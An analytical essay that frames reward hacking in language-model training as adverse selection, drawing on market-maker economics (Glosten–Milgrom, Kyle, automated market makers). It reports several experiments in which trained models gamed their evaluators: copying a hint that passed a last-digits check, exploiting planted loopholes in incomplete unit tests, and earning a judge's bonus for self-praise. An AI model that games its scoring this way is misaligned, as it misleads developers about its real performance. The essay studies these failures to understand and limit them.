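# Reward models as market makers: reward hacking understood as adverse selection

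## Why compare a reward model to a market maker?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, and developers use those scores to train that system. The method spread with chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such choices to score new answers without further human effort. But the system being trained learns to produce whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model overrates.

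Dealers in financial markets have had a similar weakness for much longer. A market maker is a dealer who posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell. Some traders know more than the dealer about what they are trading, and they trade when the price is wrong in their favour. Economists call this problem adverse selection and have studied it formally since the 1970s. If the two situations are alike enough, the economists' results may help predict when training against a reward model goes wrong, and by how much.

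### Training against a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) described the recipe that much later work starts from. The recipe produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by paid labelers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a comparison to learn from (nine answers make 36 pairs). The reward model was itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

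What links the comparisons to the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on post-training, works through step by step. Write R for the score. The probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the labeler prefers A, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would change nothing. R therefore has no natural zero, and developers have to pick one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

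Reward models are far from perfect at predicting human preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, the reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Some of the error reflects disagreement among the labelers, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Once the reward model is ready, the main training can begin. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a policy maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. People no longer label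 data at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts used for it in InstructGPT's training had no human labels.

The same loop runs with other sources of scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys training with learned reward models, language models that act as judges, and automatic checks such as unit tests for code. Here, an "evaluator" is whatever supplies the score, and it is frozen if developers leave it unchanged while the policy trains against it.

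Developers usually add a charge for straying from the starting point. Let π0 stand for the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this training, and π for the policy as it is now. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity that training maximizes on average is

R(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)].

The logarithm compares how likely the answer is now with how likely it was at the start. Its average over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence from π0, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved. The coefficient β, the KL penalty, is the amount deducted from the reward per nat. An answer that is now ten times more likely than it was under π0 has 2.3β deducted. A developer can instead choose the distance and let β adjust until the policy settles there. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes this as one of two options.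 A cap on the distance is called a KL budget, K.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) gave the same reason in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and added that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing into one type of answer. The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the same course that the makers of GLM-5 and of Kimi K2 and K3 train without it, and that rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to the problem the penalty guards against.

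### Reward hacking

That trouble is reward hacking. Let V be the true value of an output to the developer, and let e = R − V be the evaluator's error. Reward hacking occurs when training on R leads to poor results on V. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, mentions a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. It also gives a smaller example that is easier to calculate with. A householder wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and cares about them equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 despite being twice as useful.

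Skalse and colleagues then proved that such reversals are almost unavoidable. If the policy can be any probabilistic rule for choosing actions, the reward and the true value will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, except in the trivial cases where the two measures rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Knowing that a reward model can be hacked therefore tells a developer very little. It is more useful to know how much of the model's error the policy will exploit after a given amount of training.

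Stiennon and colleagues tested this directly by training policies to summarize Reddit posts, training some much more heavily than others against an early version of their reward model. They then asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the labelers' judgments diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true value falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert points out, because the policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is the wrong target.

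The errors that a policy exploits can be quite ordinary. A later reward model from Stiennon and colleagues was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers' edits improved a summary but also shortened it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy can gain reward from this error on every answer by padding its summaries, and the trained policies did write longer summaries than the supervised models they started from.

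### Market makers and adverse selection

A market maker posts two prices for an asset, such as a share. It buys at the bid and sells at the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. It has to honour the posted prices for anyone who wants to trade.

Many of a dealer's customers trade for reasons unrelated to what the share is worth, such as needing cash for a house or having a bonus to invest. Economists call them noise traders or liquidity traders. Others are informed traders, who know something the dealer does not. Suppose a dealer believes a share is worth 100 and bids 99. If bad news that is not yet public has cut its value to 80, informed traders will sell at 99. If the news is good, they will keep their shares. The dealer therefore buys too many of the bad shares and too few of the good ones, even if 100 was a fair estimate of the average.

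Adverse selection is the tendency for people to accept an open offer when it is bad for the person who made it. Jack Treynor, in a 1971 article published under the pseudonym Walter Bagehot and quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), wrote that a market maker survives only if its gains from customers who need to trade exceed its losses to customers who know something it doesn't. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) turned this idea into one of the standard formal models, in which there is a spread between the dealer's buying and selling prices even though the dealer has no costs and makes no profit.

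### The comparison

In training, the evaluator posts a price R for every output the policy could produce, and the policy determines which outputs it offers for sale. The developer then pays R for an output worth V, and overpays whenever e is positive. The payment is reinforcement, not money, and it makes the output more likely next time.

In this comparison, the reward model is a dealer that only buys, so its score corresponds to the dealer's bid and nothing in training corresponds to the ask. Scoring outputs too low also does harm, though it is less noticeable, because the policy gradually stops producing them. Machine-learning research on reward hacking developed separately from the economics of dealer markets, so conclusions that need both are inferences rather than published results.

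A reward model can be right on average over the outputs of π0, with its overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, and still be badly wrong on average over the outputs that a trained policy selects. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. Suppose a change does harm of size h, and the test's noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of h. If any measured gain counts as a pass, the change passes about one time in six. The average error is zero over all tests, but 1.53h over the tests that the change passes. Because that error is larger than the harm, the change looks like an improvement.

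Nobody in that calculation knows anything the tester doesn't. Statisticians call the effect the winner's curse, and it requires only a search for high measurements. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem in designing decision rules, where optimization can systematically exploit a model's prediction errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. Adverse selection in the market models also requires a seller who knows V better than the buyer does, and showing that a policy in training resembles such a seller takes a separate argument.

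A natural measure of the damage is the exploitation loss, the rise in average error as the policy moves away from the reference policy:

exploitation loss = (average of e under π) − (average of e under π0).

Taking a difference solves the problem that R has no fixed zero, because any constant added to R cancels. A similar quantity, the "hacking gap" in *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), is the average reward-model error under the chosen policy, without the subtraction. Another, the "proxy gap" of Wang and colleagues, is V − R, so it has the opposite sign to e.

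### A judge and 100 answers

In a hypothetical example, a language model judges each answer and either accepts it (R = 1) or rejects it (R = 0). A correct answer is worth 1 to the developer and a wrong one is worth 0. Before training, the policy gets 60 of 100 answers right. The judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 48 | 54 |
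| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 36 |
| All answers accepted | 56 | 90 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 86% | 60% |

The judge's rule is the same in both columns, but the answers have changed. Training has moved the policy towards answers that the judge accepts, so a larger share of the wrong answers are now of kinds that it fails to reject.

Suppose the trained policy still gets 60 answers right, but the judge now accepts nine in ten answers, whether they are correct or wrong. Its approval therefore carries no information about correctness. The average error has risen from −0.04, when the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones, to +0.30, an exploitation loss of 0.34. Since the number of correct answers hasn't changed, the entire increase in accepted answers, from 56 to 90, is error.

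How much should the developer have paid for an accepted answer? Glosten and Milgrom have a condition for this. In their model the dealer must "not regret, ex post, any trade", which fixes the bid as follows:

bid = expected value of V, given that someone chooses to sell at that bid.

A regret-free quote has to account for who chooses to sell. A dealer who bids the average value of a share will lose money, because the shares people bring in are worth less than average. In the example, the regret-free price of an accepted answer is 0.86 before training and 0.60 afterwards. A developer who measured 0.86 on the reference policy's answers and kept using it after training would overvalue the 90 accepted answers by about 23 correct answers in total. Measuring more carefully before training would not have helped, since the right price depends on who is selling as well as on what the judge can see.

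*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a much more extreme case with a real model. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a string of digits according to set rules, and an automatic check scored its answers by the last two digits alone. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint would pass. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so the regret-free price of a pass had fallen to about 0.02.

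The hint made this a deliberate trap, and the check, unlike the judge above, never rejected a correct answer. In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues found that the effect of rising acceptance depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness improved along with the score. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it fell throughout.

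A developer cannot distinguish these outcomes using only the scores. In the 100-answer example, the developer would see only that acceptance rose from 56 to 90. Moya and colleagues proved that, for a fixed check, the complete record of training has the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or many are wrong. To learn that an accepted answer is now worth 0.60, the developer needs information about correctness from a source other than the judge.

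## How do market makers lose to better-informed traders, and how do they stay in business?

A market maker can stay in business only if it earns enough from its other customers to cover its losses to informed traders. Economists have worked out how much those customers must pay and when their payments can't cover the losses.

### The customers who pay

Treynor's 1971 article, which he signed as Bagehot, sorted a dealer's customers into three groups: informed traders, people who trade for ordinary investment reasons, and people who wrongly believe they have special information. *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022) sets out these groups in a table. The dealer gains from the last two groups. Later models usually merge them because neither group's orders reveal anything about the share's value, and "noise traders" here means both.

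*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* quotes Bagehot's observation that a larger spread reduces what the dealer loses to informed customers and raises what it earns from the others. For example, a trader who knows that a share is worth 102 will buy at 101 but not at 103, while someone investing a bonus may buy at either price, and the dealer earns more if they buy at 103.

Ordinary investors tend to overlook what they lose by trading. In *The Only Game in Town*, an article reprinted under his own name, Treynor (1995) criticizes the belief that trading at random is as likely to make money as to lose it, since the spread makes it lose money on average. In *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, Treynor (1981) added that investors imagine the person on the other side of a trade as a random member of the investing public, when that person actually comes from the much smaller group who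 have a reason to trade. He thought this cost investors far more than commissions and transfer taxes.

### Quotes for a share worth 0 or 1

Bagehot gave no formula for the spread. Glosten and Milgrom derived one from what a dealer would learn from each order. In their model, traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy one share at the ask, sell one at the bid, or leave. The dealer doesn't know which traders are informed but does know how common they are.

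Suppose that a share will turn out to be worth 0 or 1, with even odds. A fraction μ of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price. If the share is worth 1, all the informed traders want to buy and so do half of the others, so the next trader buys with probability μ + (1 − μ)/2, or (1 + μ)/2. If the share is worth 0, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − μ)/2. The two values were equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule puts the probability that the share is worth 1, given that someone has just bought it, at (1 + μ)/2. That is also the share's expected value after a purchase, and therefore the regret-free ask. The same reasoning for a sale gives the bid:

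ask = (1 + μ)/2, bid = (1 − μ)/2, spread = μ.

*The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (Nakamura, 2026) gives a spread of μΔ for any two equally likely values that are Δ apart.

| | 10% informed | 50% informed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Bid | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Gain per informed trade | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Average loss per uninformed trade | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total moved from uninformed to informed, per 100 trades | 4.5 | 12.5 |

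The dealer breaks even in both columns. If 10 of 100 traders are informed, those 10 gain 0.45 each and the other 90 lose 0.05 each, so gains and losses both total 4.5. When informed traders are more common, each of them earns less, because the dealer moves its prices further from 0.50 to allow for them.

The dealer quotes two prices because a purchase suggests the share is worth more and a sale suggests it is worth less. The ask is what the dealer will estimate the share is worth if the next trader buys, and the bid is what it will estimate if the next trader sells. If the next trader buys at 0.55, the dealer's estimate becomes 0.55, and its new ask and bid are about 0.60 and 0.50. The spread includes no compensation for risk, because this dealer is indifferent to risk.

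If the spread only covered the dealer's expenses, prices would bounce between bid and ask, so a rise would tend to be followed by a fall. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a purchase raises the dealer's estimate of the asset's value, and the estimate has no tendency to fall back, so successive price changes are uncorrelated. Real spreads cover both expenses and losses to better-informed traders, and the amount of bounce gives some indication of the size of each part.

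Glosten and Milgrom proved that the spread widens if the informed traders have better information, if there are more of them relative to the others, or if the uninformed become more sensitive to price. They compared dealers at a single moment with the same trading history. Over time, having more informed traders also helps narrow the spread, because the dealer learns from their orders what the share is worth. If the share in the 0-or-1 example is instead worth 1 or 11, raising the informed fraction from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the spread for any given beliefs of the dealer, but the dealer becomes nearly certain of the value in about a quarter of the time.

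If the share's value keeps changing, the dealer never finishes learning it. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* examines this case and finds that the fraction of informed traders has no effect on the spread in the long run. When informed traders are rare, any one order is less likely to come from one. But the dealer has also learned less, so an informed trader is likely to have found a larger error in the dealer's price. In the paper's model, these two effects cancel exactly. Faster changes in the share's value do widen the long-run spread.

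### When the market shuts

The uninformed traders in the 0-or-1 example would pay any price, so a dealer can always raise the ask until its profits from them cover its losses to informed traders. The market therefore stays open even if 99% of traders are informed, with an ask of 0.995 and a bid of 0.005.

Real customers can refuse to trade. In another version of their example, Glosten and Milgrom let uninformed traders differ in how much they want the share. Each trader values it at its expected value times a personal factor, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Someone with a factor of 1.2 will pay up to 0.60 for a share with an expected value of 0.50. Every increase in the ask now drives some of these customers away, and the dealer has to recover its losses to informed traders from those who remain.

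For the share worth 0 or 1, the break-even ask becomes ½ + μ/(2(1 − μ)). When 10% of traders are informed, the ask is 0.56, hardly different from before. At 30%, it is 0.71 instead of 0.65. At 50%, the ask reaches 1, which no uninformed trader will pay, and the bid falls to 0, so trading stops even though half of the potential customers are uninformed.

The share of informed traders at which a market maker can no longer break even depends on the odds of each value and on how sensitive uninformed traders are to price. Glosten and Milgrom report that for a share worth 1 or 11, no ask breaks even when 30% of traders are informed. Their equation gives that result if the chance of the higher value is one in five, for instance, but at even odds an ask of about 7.9 would still break even. In their example, the market maker can still post a bid that breaks even, because uninformed sellers are less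 sensitive to price than uninformed buyers.

A market that has closed in this way tends to stay closed. The dealer learns from orders, so without them it has no reason to narrow its quotes. Trading resumes only if the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom pointed out that everyone in their example could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and made them up on others. A dealer facing competition can't do this, because rivals would undercut it on the profitable trades. One remedy Glosten and Milgrom suggested was to give the dealer some monopoly power and limit its spread.

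Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 showed that private information alone won't get people to trade if they are rational, start from the same beliefs and have nothing else to gain by trading. Under these conditions, the only reason to accept an offer is that it is a bad one for whoever made it. The first pair of formulas gives the same result when μ = 1, because the ask is then 1 and the bid is 0, and an informed trader gains nothing at either price. Glosten and Milgrom therefore had to give some of their traders another motive, such as a need for cash.

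### An insider who chooses how much to trade

Each order in Glosten and Milgrom's model is for a single share, so informed traders trade whenever the price is profitable. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) studies an insider who can trade any quantity but moves the price by trading.

In the one-period version, a single insider knows the share's value v. Everyone else knows only that v comes from a normal distribution with mean p0 and variance Σ0. Noise traders place a combined order u, normally distributed with mean zero and variance σu². The insider chooses an order x without seeing u. Market makers then see only the total, x + u, and set the price to the share's expected value given that total.

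Kyle looked for a solution in which the price moves in a straight line with the total order:

p = p0 + λ(x + u).

The coefficient λ is the price impact, the amount by which the price rises for each additional share bought. The insider expects a profit of x(v − p0 − λx). A larger order earns the margin on more shares but also shrinks the margin, and the best compromise is

x = (v − p0)/(2λ), with an expected profit of (v − p0)²/(4λ).

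The market makers, for their part, need the value of λ that makes the price an accurate prediction of v. Write β for 1/(2λ), the number of shares that the insider buys per dollar of mispricing. The standard formula for predicting one normal variable from another gives λ = βΣ0/(β²Σ0 + σu²), and substituting for β leaves

λ = ½√(Σ0/σu²).

Price impact is therefore high when the insider is likely to know a lot and low when there is plenty of noise trading. Averaged over the possible values of v, the insider's profit is ½√(Σ0σu²).

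Suppose the market makers expect a share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows the share is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares, pushes the expected price up to $105, and expects to make $5,000. At the same λ, an insider who knows the share is worth $120 buys 2,000 shares and expects to make $20,000, so doubling the mispricing quadruples the expected profit.

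When the share's value becomes more uncertain, the insider's average profit rises less if the market makers know about the change and adjust λ. If the standard deviation of the value doubles to $20 and λ stays at half a cent, the insider's average profit rises from $5,000 to $20,000. The noise traders still lose only $5,000, so the market makers lose the other $15,000. If the market makers instead raise λ to one cent, as Kyle's formula requires, the insider makes $10,000 on average, all of it from the noise traders, and the market makers break even.

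Kyle called the noise traders' orders camouflage for the insider, because they prevent the market makers from working out x and, from x, the value of the share. If noise trading doubles, price impact halves, the insider trades twice as much and makes twice the profit, and prices are as accurate as before. As noise trading shrinks towards zero, so does the insider's profit, however much the insider knows.

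Kyle also found that exactly half of the insider's information reaches the price, in the sense that the variance of the market makers' uncertainty about v falls from Σ0 to Σ0/2. The insider limits its trading so that the expected price moves only halfway from p0 to v. Its orders then vary as much as the noise traders' do, so half of the variation in the total order comes from information. More noise trading doesn't change this proportion, because the insider trades more to match. If there are many rounds of trading, the insider's trades reveal the information gradually, and by the end the price contains all of it.

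### Quotes that stay put

Both models let the market maker choose the best price given what it sees. Nakamura considers a market maker that has to follow a rule based on poorer information. In the 0-or-1 example, suppose half of the traders are informed and a privacy system shows the dealer the wrong direction for one order in ten, although each order still goes through as the trader intended. If the dealer quotes the expected value given what it is shown, its quotes are 0.70 and 0.30 when they should be 0.75 and 0.25, so it loses an average of 0.05 per trade.

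The dealer makes this loss because it is committed to the rule. If it were free to allow for the wrong reports, it could break even by widening its quotes again or charging a fee of 0.05 per trade. Nakamura proves more generally that a dealer that prices efficiently on a coarser signal than the orders it settles loses money whenever those orders are positively correlated with the part of the share's value that the price misses.

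A frozen evaluator is committed in a stronger sense, since its scores don't respond to the policy's outputs at all. The closest market equivalent is a dealer who posts prices and leaves them unchanged. Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, described such quotes as options. A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a set price, and a put option is the right to sell. A posted ask gives any trader a call, and a posted bid gives any trader a put. Option buyers normally pay in advance, but traders pay nothing for these options, so the dealer has to recover their cost through the spread.

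Suppose a dealer leaves quotes of 99 and 101 standing while news moves a share's value from 100 to either 95 or 105. The first trader to hear the news makes 4, by selling at 99 or buying at 101. If the news moves the value by 10 instead of 5, the trader makes 9, so doubling the movement more than doubles the dealer's loss. Copeland and Galai concluded that the spread should rise with the variability of the share's returns. They also expected it to be narrower in more active markets. Their dealer chooses the spread that maximizes its profit, whereas in Glosten and Milgrom's model competition drives the dealer's profit to zero.

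### What a fixed pricing rule costs

Cryptocurrency exchanges provide an unusually clear example. An automated market maker is a program on a blockchain that holds a pool of two assets and lets anyone exchange one for the other at prices set by a formula. People who deposit assets in the pool receive the trading fees. The idea grew out of prediction markets, where formulas such as the logarithmic market scoring rule already set prices automatically. The second version of the exchange Uniswap uses a common design called the constant-product rule, which requires the product of the two assets' quantities to stay the same.

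*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) calculates what such a pool loses. When the price changes on other exchanges, the pool's price stays the same until somebody trades. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, buy from the pool if its price is too low and sell to it if its price is too high, until the difference is gone. They only need to know the current price elsewhere, so their profit is much easier to calculate than an insider's.

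Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000, so that ether costs $2,000 and the pool is worth $400,000. The price elsewhere then rises by 5% to $2,100. Arbitrageurs remove 2.41 ether and pay in $4,939, which brings the pool's price to $2,100 as well. The ether they took is worth $5,061, so they make $122 at the depositors' expense. If the price had fallen by 5% instead, they would have made $128, for an average of $125 across the two moves.

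That loss has a simple formula. The arbitrageurs pay an average price about halfway between the old one and the new one, so on each unit they gain half of the price change. Under the constant-product rule, a small proportional price change r leads them to trade ether worth r/4 of the pool's value. Their gain is half of r times that amount, or r²/8 of the pool. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of proportional price changes over a unit of time, so r² averages σ² and

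average loss = σ²/8 of the pool's value per unit of time.

At a daily volatility of 5%, this comes to 0.03125% a day, or $125 on $400,000, which matches the calculation above. Doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. Over a year at 5% daily volatility, the loss would add up to about 11% of the pool's value.

Milionis and colleagues named this quantity loss-versus-rebalancing. It compares the pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at outside market prices. Suppose a pool starts with one unit of each asset at a price of 1, and the price rises to 1.4 and then returns to 1. The pool ends up worth 2.00, the same as if its owner had simply held the assets, so a comparison with holding shows no loss. The same trades at market prices would have left a portfolio worth 2.06, because the pool sold below the market price on the way up and bought above it on the way down. Price movements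 in either direction add to this loss, and no later movement reverses it.

A pool's loss depends on its pricing rule, because the loss is proportional to how much the pool will trade for a given change in price. A rule that offers more at nearly the same price is more useful to customers but costs depositors more. Uniswap v3 lets depositors concentrate their money within a chosen range of prices, and the loss per dollar deposited grows without limit as that range narrows around the current price.

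### How fees reduce the loss

The formula assumes that arbitrageurs pay no fees. A follow-up paper, *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden, 2023), adds a proportional fee γ, which works much like a spread. With the fee, arbitrageurs ignore any price difference smaller than γ. When the difference is larger, competition prevents them from waiting for it to grow, so they trade immediately and stop once it shrinks to γ.

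They can act only when the blockchain adds a new block of transactions. If blocks arrive at random with an average gap of Δt, the fraction that contain a profitable arbitrage trade is

1 / [1 + (γ/σ)√(2/Δt)].

With a fee of 0.3%, a daily volatility of 5% and a new block every 12 seconds, this fraction is about 12%. When fees are low and blocks are frequent, arbitrageurs also keep this fraction of the original loss, and the rest returns to the pool as fees. In the $400,000 pool, arbitrageurs would keep about $15 of the $125 and pay back $110. A fee of 0.01% would leave them with about $101.

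The fee makes the pool's price less accurate, because nobody finds it worth trading when the gap between that price and the market's is too small to cover the fee. In the example, the typical error is 0.06% without a fee and 0.20% with a fee of 0.3%. More frequent blocks would reduce both the error and the arbitrageurs' profit, because the market price would have less time to move between blocks.

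A fee that works in calm markets may not be enough in volatile ones. If daily volatility doubles to 10%, the loss without a fee rises from $125 to $500 a day, and price differences exceed the fee more often. The arbitrageurs' net profit rises about sevenfold, from about $15 a day to $109.

Arbitrageurs trade only when they will make a profit after the fee, so they never pay back everything they take. Noise traders have to cover the rest, as Bagehot said. At a fee of 0.3%, covering $15 takes about $5,000 of noise trading a day, and covering $109 takes about $36,000. Milionis and colleagues estimated that the Uniswap pool for ether and a dollar-linked token had enough noise trading between August 2021 and July 2022, when its fees exceeded its loss-versus-rebalancing by about 8% of the pool's value a year. Depositors who did not hedge against changes in the price of ether still lost about 6%.

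## Does a policy in training behave like an informed trader?

An informed trader in Glosten and Milgrom's model knows what the share is worth, profits only if the dealer has mispriced it, and otherwise doesn't trade. A policy at the start of training, by contrast, knows nothing about the evaluator's errors, can raise its score by giving better answers, and has to answer every prompt. But some policies learn where their evaluator goes wrong, and the comparison fits them much better.

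### Both sides can gain

An insider who buys a share worth v at a price p makes v − p, and the people on the other side of the trade lose the same amount. Training doesn't have to work this way. The policy's reward R is the value V plus an error e, so an extra point of value raises R as much as an extra point of error.

How a rise in the score divides between the two depends on the answers that the reference policy was already giving. The objective with a KL penalty has a known optimum, in which each answer's probability is its probability under π0 multiplied by exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is large, so that the policy moves only a little, the average of any quantity changes by its covariance with R, divided by β. For value and error, that gives

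change in average V ≈ [Var(V) + Cov(V, e)] / β

change in average e ≈ [Var(e) + Cov(V, e)] / β,

where the variances and covariances are those of π0's answers to a prompt. If errors have nothing to do with value, both averages rise. With equal variances, half of the increase in score is real improvement and half is exploitation loss, so the developer overpays and is still better off. Value falls only if the evaluator overrates bad answers so consistently that Cov(V, e) is below −Var(V).

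The formulas hold regardless of what the policy knows. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for the broader question of why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced both outcomes in a test environment called CHERRL. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, against a larger one that judged its answers by a written list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Before training, the policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. When the bonus was for particular words, the policy learned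 to exploit it and still reached 44.4, but when the bonus was for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. On a test of instruction following, all three policies that exploited a bonus scored lower than before training.

Overrating answers is also less serious for a developer than overpaying for shares is for a dealer. A dealer who pays a dollar too much for every share loses a dollar per share, but Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator that overrates every answer by one point does no harm. Exploitation loss therefore measures how far the score overstates the improvement, while whether the developer is worse off depends only on V.

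### Who are the noise traders?

A market maker covers its losses to informed traders with what it earns from everyone else, but an evaluator deals with only one policy. The closest equivalent to a noise trader's order is a change in the policy that raises R because it raises V. The developer gains from training as long as these improvements outweigh the harm from exploited errors.

Honest improvements resemble noise trades only loosely. Noise traders lose money on their trades, while nobody loses when an answer gets better. Noise traders also keep arriving, because someone always has money to invest, whereas honest improvements run out. Suppose honest improvements raise V by 0.16, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 in successive rounds of training, while exploited errors lower it by 0.03 in every round. V then rises for three rounds and falls for two, although neither the evaluator nor the rate of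 exploitation has changed.

Once a policy answers about as well as it can, it can raise its score only by exploiting the reward model's errors. The developer is then like a dealer whose customers are all informed traders. That dealer could protect itself by quoting prices at which nobody gains from trading. A frozen reward model keeps giving the same scores, so the developer has to end training, which is equivalent to closing the market.

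*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a training run that followed this course. A coding model with 14 billion parameters was rewarded for the share of tests its programs passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three planted loopholes. A full set of tests, not used in the reward, stood in for true value. The score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the score on the full tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Because the score on the incomplete tests rises in both periods, the early real gains make the later exploitation harder to notice, much as noise traders' orders hide the insider in Kyle's model.

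### Every prompt gets an answer

A trader who thinks the bid is too low can keep the share, but a policy must always produce some answer, because its probabilities over possible answers must add up to one. If a judge underrates every answer to a prompt, the policy moves towards the answers that the judge underrates least.

Underestimates can therefore do as much damage as overestimates. Scoring a correct answer two points too low favours a wrong answer just as strongly as scoring the wrong answer two points too high. A dealer, by contrast, loses some business when it bids too low but loses money when it bids too high.

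Subtracting five points from every score does not protect an evaluator the way lowering every bid can protect a dealer. CHERRL and the coding experiment both train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, so any amount the scores share cancels. To act as a spread, a deduction has to be larger for some answers than for others. The alternative is to let the policy decline to answer, for instance by giving a fixed score to the reply "I don't know". Deducting the same amount from all other answers would then change how they compare with that reply.

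### Search without knowledge

A developer can exploit an evaluator's errors without training anything, and without anyone knowing which answers the evaluator has overrated. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy produces n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that value and error vary independently among the answers, each with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 16 answers will then score 2.5 points above average, of which 1.25 points are value and 1.25 are error.

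This is the winner's curse again, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse when someone chooses among options by their estimated value. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and options whose value is hard to estimate are more likely to be chosen. Suppose a judge scores 20 answers to a prompt. Ten are familiar in kind and worth 5 points each, and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are unfamiliar and worth 2 points each, and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 4. The judge is right on average about both kinds, but an unfamiliar answer gets the top score about three times in four.

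AI safety researchers call the result Goodhart's curse when a powerful optimizer makes the selection. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. Goodhart's curse combines this observation with the optimizer's curse. A system that searches hard for high R will find the places where R exceeds V, because those places have high R. The system doesn't have to be hostile or, as Wahi notes, understand the evaluator's defect. In one of Wahi's examples, automatically revising a prompt raised the share of a model's explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt included vocabulary that the judge favored, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

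Search and knowledge should be distinguishable in the data. Best-of-n sampling selects by score alone, so it is equally likely to choose any of the answers to a prompt that have the same score. The average value of an answer with a given score is therefore the same after selection as before. This is also true of the optimum with a KL penalty, because exp(R/β) depends only on R. A developer who has measured the average value at each score on π0's answers can predict how far the scores of selected answers will exceed their value. But π0 rarely produces the highest-scoring answers, so there are few of them to measure.

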